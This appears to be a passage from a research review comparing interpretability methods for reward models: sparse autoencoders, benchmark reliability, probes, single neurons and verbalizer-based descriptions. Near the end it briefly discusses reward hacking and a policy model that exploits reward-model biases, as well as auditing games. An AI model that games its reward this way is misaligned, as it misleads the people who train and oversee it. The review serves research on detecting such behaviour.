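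However, this version is less random than it sounds, because training still had plenty of room to give each feature a meaning. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also reach 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far above chance, as two random directions in a model with 2,304 activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

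The fully fixed versions are a better control, and they did worse. They explained about 60% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.63 on causal editing, while the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.72–0.74. The near-equal editing scores mentioned earlier therefore apply only to the version whose directions could change. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of labels were more than 70% accurate, so training does seem to make features easier to describe.

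The fixed versions came closest to the ordinary autoencoder on probing, which selects the one feature that best separates two classes of text. The fixed decoder matched the ordinary autoencoder's accuracy of 0.70, and the fixed encoder reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. In a dictionary this large, some features will match a concept by chance. A feature that separates honest from dishonest answers is therefore weak evidence that a reward model scores honesty, even if the label is correct.

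Ablation is better evidence that the model uses a feature, and a dictionary with fixed random directions would be a useful additional control. If suppressing the features for web addresses removes a reward model's penalty with both the trained dictionary and the random one, the penalty is real, but the experiment gives no reason to think that the trained features are the units the model uses.

### Choosing between dictionaries

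Researchers often compare dictionaries with SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Chanin audited six of its measures, first running each one five times on the same dictionary and changing only the random seed. The table shows how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with five features on 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
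| Accuracy of labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Changing a fact by editing features | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Removing a spurious cue by ablating ten features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Damaging one classifier but not related ones by ablating 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The label scores of the ordinary and nearly random dictionaries differ by two percentage points, which is barely more than noise by this standard.

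The second check followed the scores during training. With 500 features ablated, the last two measures in the table fell as training continued, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one.

The third check used artificial activations with known features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders and compared them with a perfect dictionary made from the true features. On the test of removing a spurious cue, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. When Chanin ablated 500 features instead of ten, better dictionaries tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

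That test resembles the attempts to remove a bias from a reward model. It trains a classifier on data in which two attributes always occur together, such as being male and being a doctor, then ablates the features for the unwanted attribute. Chanin's results suggest that a developer should not use this score to choose a dictionary for debiasing. They do not undermine the finding that suppressing formatting features makes reward models more accurate, because Sun and colleagues measured accuracy directly.

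Even the better measures often fail to distinguish similar dictionaries. When Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random starts each, only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants reliably, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. For many of the others, which variant scored best depended on the random start. Chanin could not check label accuracy against the true features, because those features were artificial directions with no meaning to put into words. Nobody therefore knows how well label accuracy, the measure most relevant to a written description, tracks a dictionary's real quality.

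### Features compared with ordinary probes

If features capture the concepts a model uses, they should help a classifier that has little data or noisy labels. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on their 113 datasets, on subjects such as grammar, emotions and news headlines. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations of a Gemma 2 model, and others on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether adding the feature-based classifiers to the ordinary ones improved results, choosing the best classifier for each dataset on validation data.

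With plenty of data, this procedure chose features for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Features gave no meaningful improvement with few examples, unbalanced classes or noisy labels. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, as in the French translations.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make features look useful. Classifiers that used features only from the last token beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. Using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text raised this share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baseline classifiers could also use the whole text.

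This applies fairly directly to reward models, because an ordinary reward head is itself a linear classifier trained on activations. A developer who only wants to detect a known quality, such as flattery, should probably train a classifier on the activations. SparseRM's results support this, since its small network ranked pairs slightly better when given all the activations than when given feature strengths.

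Kantamneni and colleagues list Riggs and Brinkmann's study of the GPT-J reward model among three cases where features helped with a practical task. They call the results promising, but point out that each study examined a single example in detail, with baselines of varying rigour. This criticism is fair, and a reader made a similar one when Riggs and Brinkmann published their work.

They also describe a baseline that would suit a reward model. They trained a classifier to distinguish human text from ChatGPT's, ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and found that it was most active on punctuation. This led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts in the dataset usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A researcher could train a similar classifier to separate responses that a reward model scores highly from those it scores poorly, then read the tokens that activate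 it. However, the classifier would give only one direction, which might mix politeness, length and web addresses, while a dictionary can list them separately.

### Features as a source of hypotheses

Features can be useful whatever these scores are, because a dictionary can suggest preferences that nobody thought to label and that a classifier would therefore miss. Researchers can test a suggested preference without relying on the autoencoder, by rewriting responses, counting examples in the data or retraining the model. A wrong label leads to one failed experiment, so even a partly random dictionary is useful if some of its suggestions are right.

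Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that was active on ungrammatical text in CoLA, an established dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the sentences where the feature did not match CoLA's labels also looked ungrammatical to the researchers. They then used three language models to classify 1,000 sentences, and the majority classification differed from the original label for 25% of them. This check did not use the autoencoder, so its result would hold even if the feature's label were wrong.

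They later found that logistic regression could identify the same errors, though a defender of the feature can reply that they looked only because of the feature. The feature also did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but this advantage is partly misleading because the two were about equally accurate overall on the corrected labels. The feature must therefore have done worse on the sentences that were labelled correctly from the start.

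In reward modelling, the best example is the preference for unsafe answers that Movva and colleagues found in Arena votes. A language model given the same pairs did not identify this preference, and reversing the labels of 1,000 pairs confirmed that it affected the reward model.

Looking inside models is also becoming more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. The need to look inside is a reason to use any method that works, not sparse autoencoders in particular. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to decompose models completely towards work with nearer safety uses, such as monitoring and finding the causes of bad behaviour. An incomplete dictionary is more acceptable for finding leads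 than for describing a model completely.

The argument has two limits. Checking false leads takes time, which may partly explain why features gave investigators little benefit in *AuditBench*. A list of hypotheses also cannot show that a preference is absent, so a developer can use features to discover that a reward model favours apologies, but not to certify that it has no other unwanted preferences.

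### Single neurons

Researchers can use a model's own neurons as features instead of training a sparse autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by the passages that activate them, their descriptions and what they add to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than trained classifiers, much like the features in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

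For a reward model, neurons would have a technical advantage. Each neuron adds its activation *a_j* times a fixed vector **v**_j to the activations that later layers read. At the response's last token, its direct contribution to the score is therefore

$$a_j\,(\mathbf{w}_r \cdot \mathbf{v}_j)$$

apart from a final rescaling step. A neuron with activation 3 and a weight of −0.4 would lower the score by 1.2. There is no reconstruction error, though the attention layers also contribute and need their own explanation. Like any direct contribution, this number may not match the effect of an ablation.

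The list of neurons could be long. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer on each token, which raised their model's loss by 2.9%. For the same rise in loss, inneratom-ai found that Gemma 3 models need between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons. SARM's score has at most 192 terms, but these don't explain the earlier layers.

Neuron labels can go wrong in the same ways as feature labels. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions because the labelling tool used only the preceding text, while the neuron was often predicting that "boat" would come next. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a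 news report, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

Shinoda and colleagues reduced several biases in reward models by suppressing neurons, but they chose the biases in advance. Their study shows that neurons can help correct a known preference. It does not show whether neurons can reveal preferences that researchers don't already know about.

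### Sentences generated from activations

The natural language autoencoder, which helped investigators in the auditing game, describes each activation in a few short phrases instead of using labels. A copy of the model being studied, called the verbalizer, writes these descriptions. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the activation can be reconstructed more accurately from its description.

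Šekrst and Geld argue that this reward measures whether a description identifies an activation, not whether the description is true. Suppose a reward model rewards length, and apologies appear only in long responses in its data. The description "the assistant apologizes" might be enough to recover the activation, but it would give the wrong reason for the high score. A description can also allow accurate reconstruction without being readable English, so the developers first train the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and then penalize large departures from that style.

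The descriptions are also incomplete. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variance in one layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. The missing variance could affect a decision, as could the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder doesn't reconstruct.

Besides measuring reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description of a model's activations would change its output. When a model was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", they changed that word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In a simple reward-hacking test, changing "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" in the description also changed the model's answers.

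Šekrst and Geld accept that these states affect behaviour but doubt that the second experiment reveals a belief about reward. Their objection is that the added difference contains the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if it had been given a new instruction. This objection is reasonable and applies equally to steering with sparse features.

All three models are policies. The method would need changes to work on a reward model, which outputs a number and can't write a description. A researcher could build the verbalizer from the language model that the reward model started as, then check whether the reconstructed activations preserve the score gap between two responses. For policies, the chocolate recipes are a good test. The researcher could replace "reward-model bias" with "the user's taste" in the description and add the resulting difference to the activations. If the model's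 belief about reward models causes the behaviour, this edit should make the model add chocolate less often for users who dislike it.
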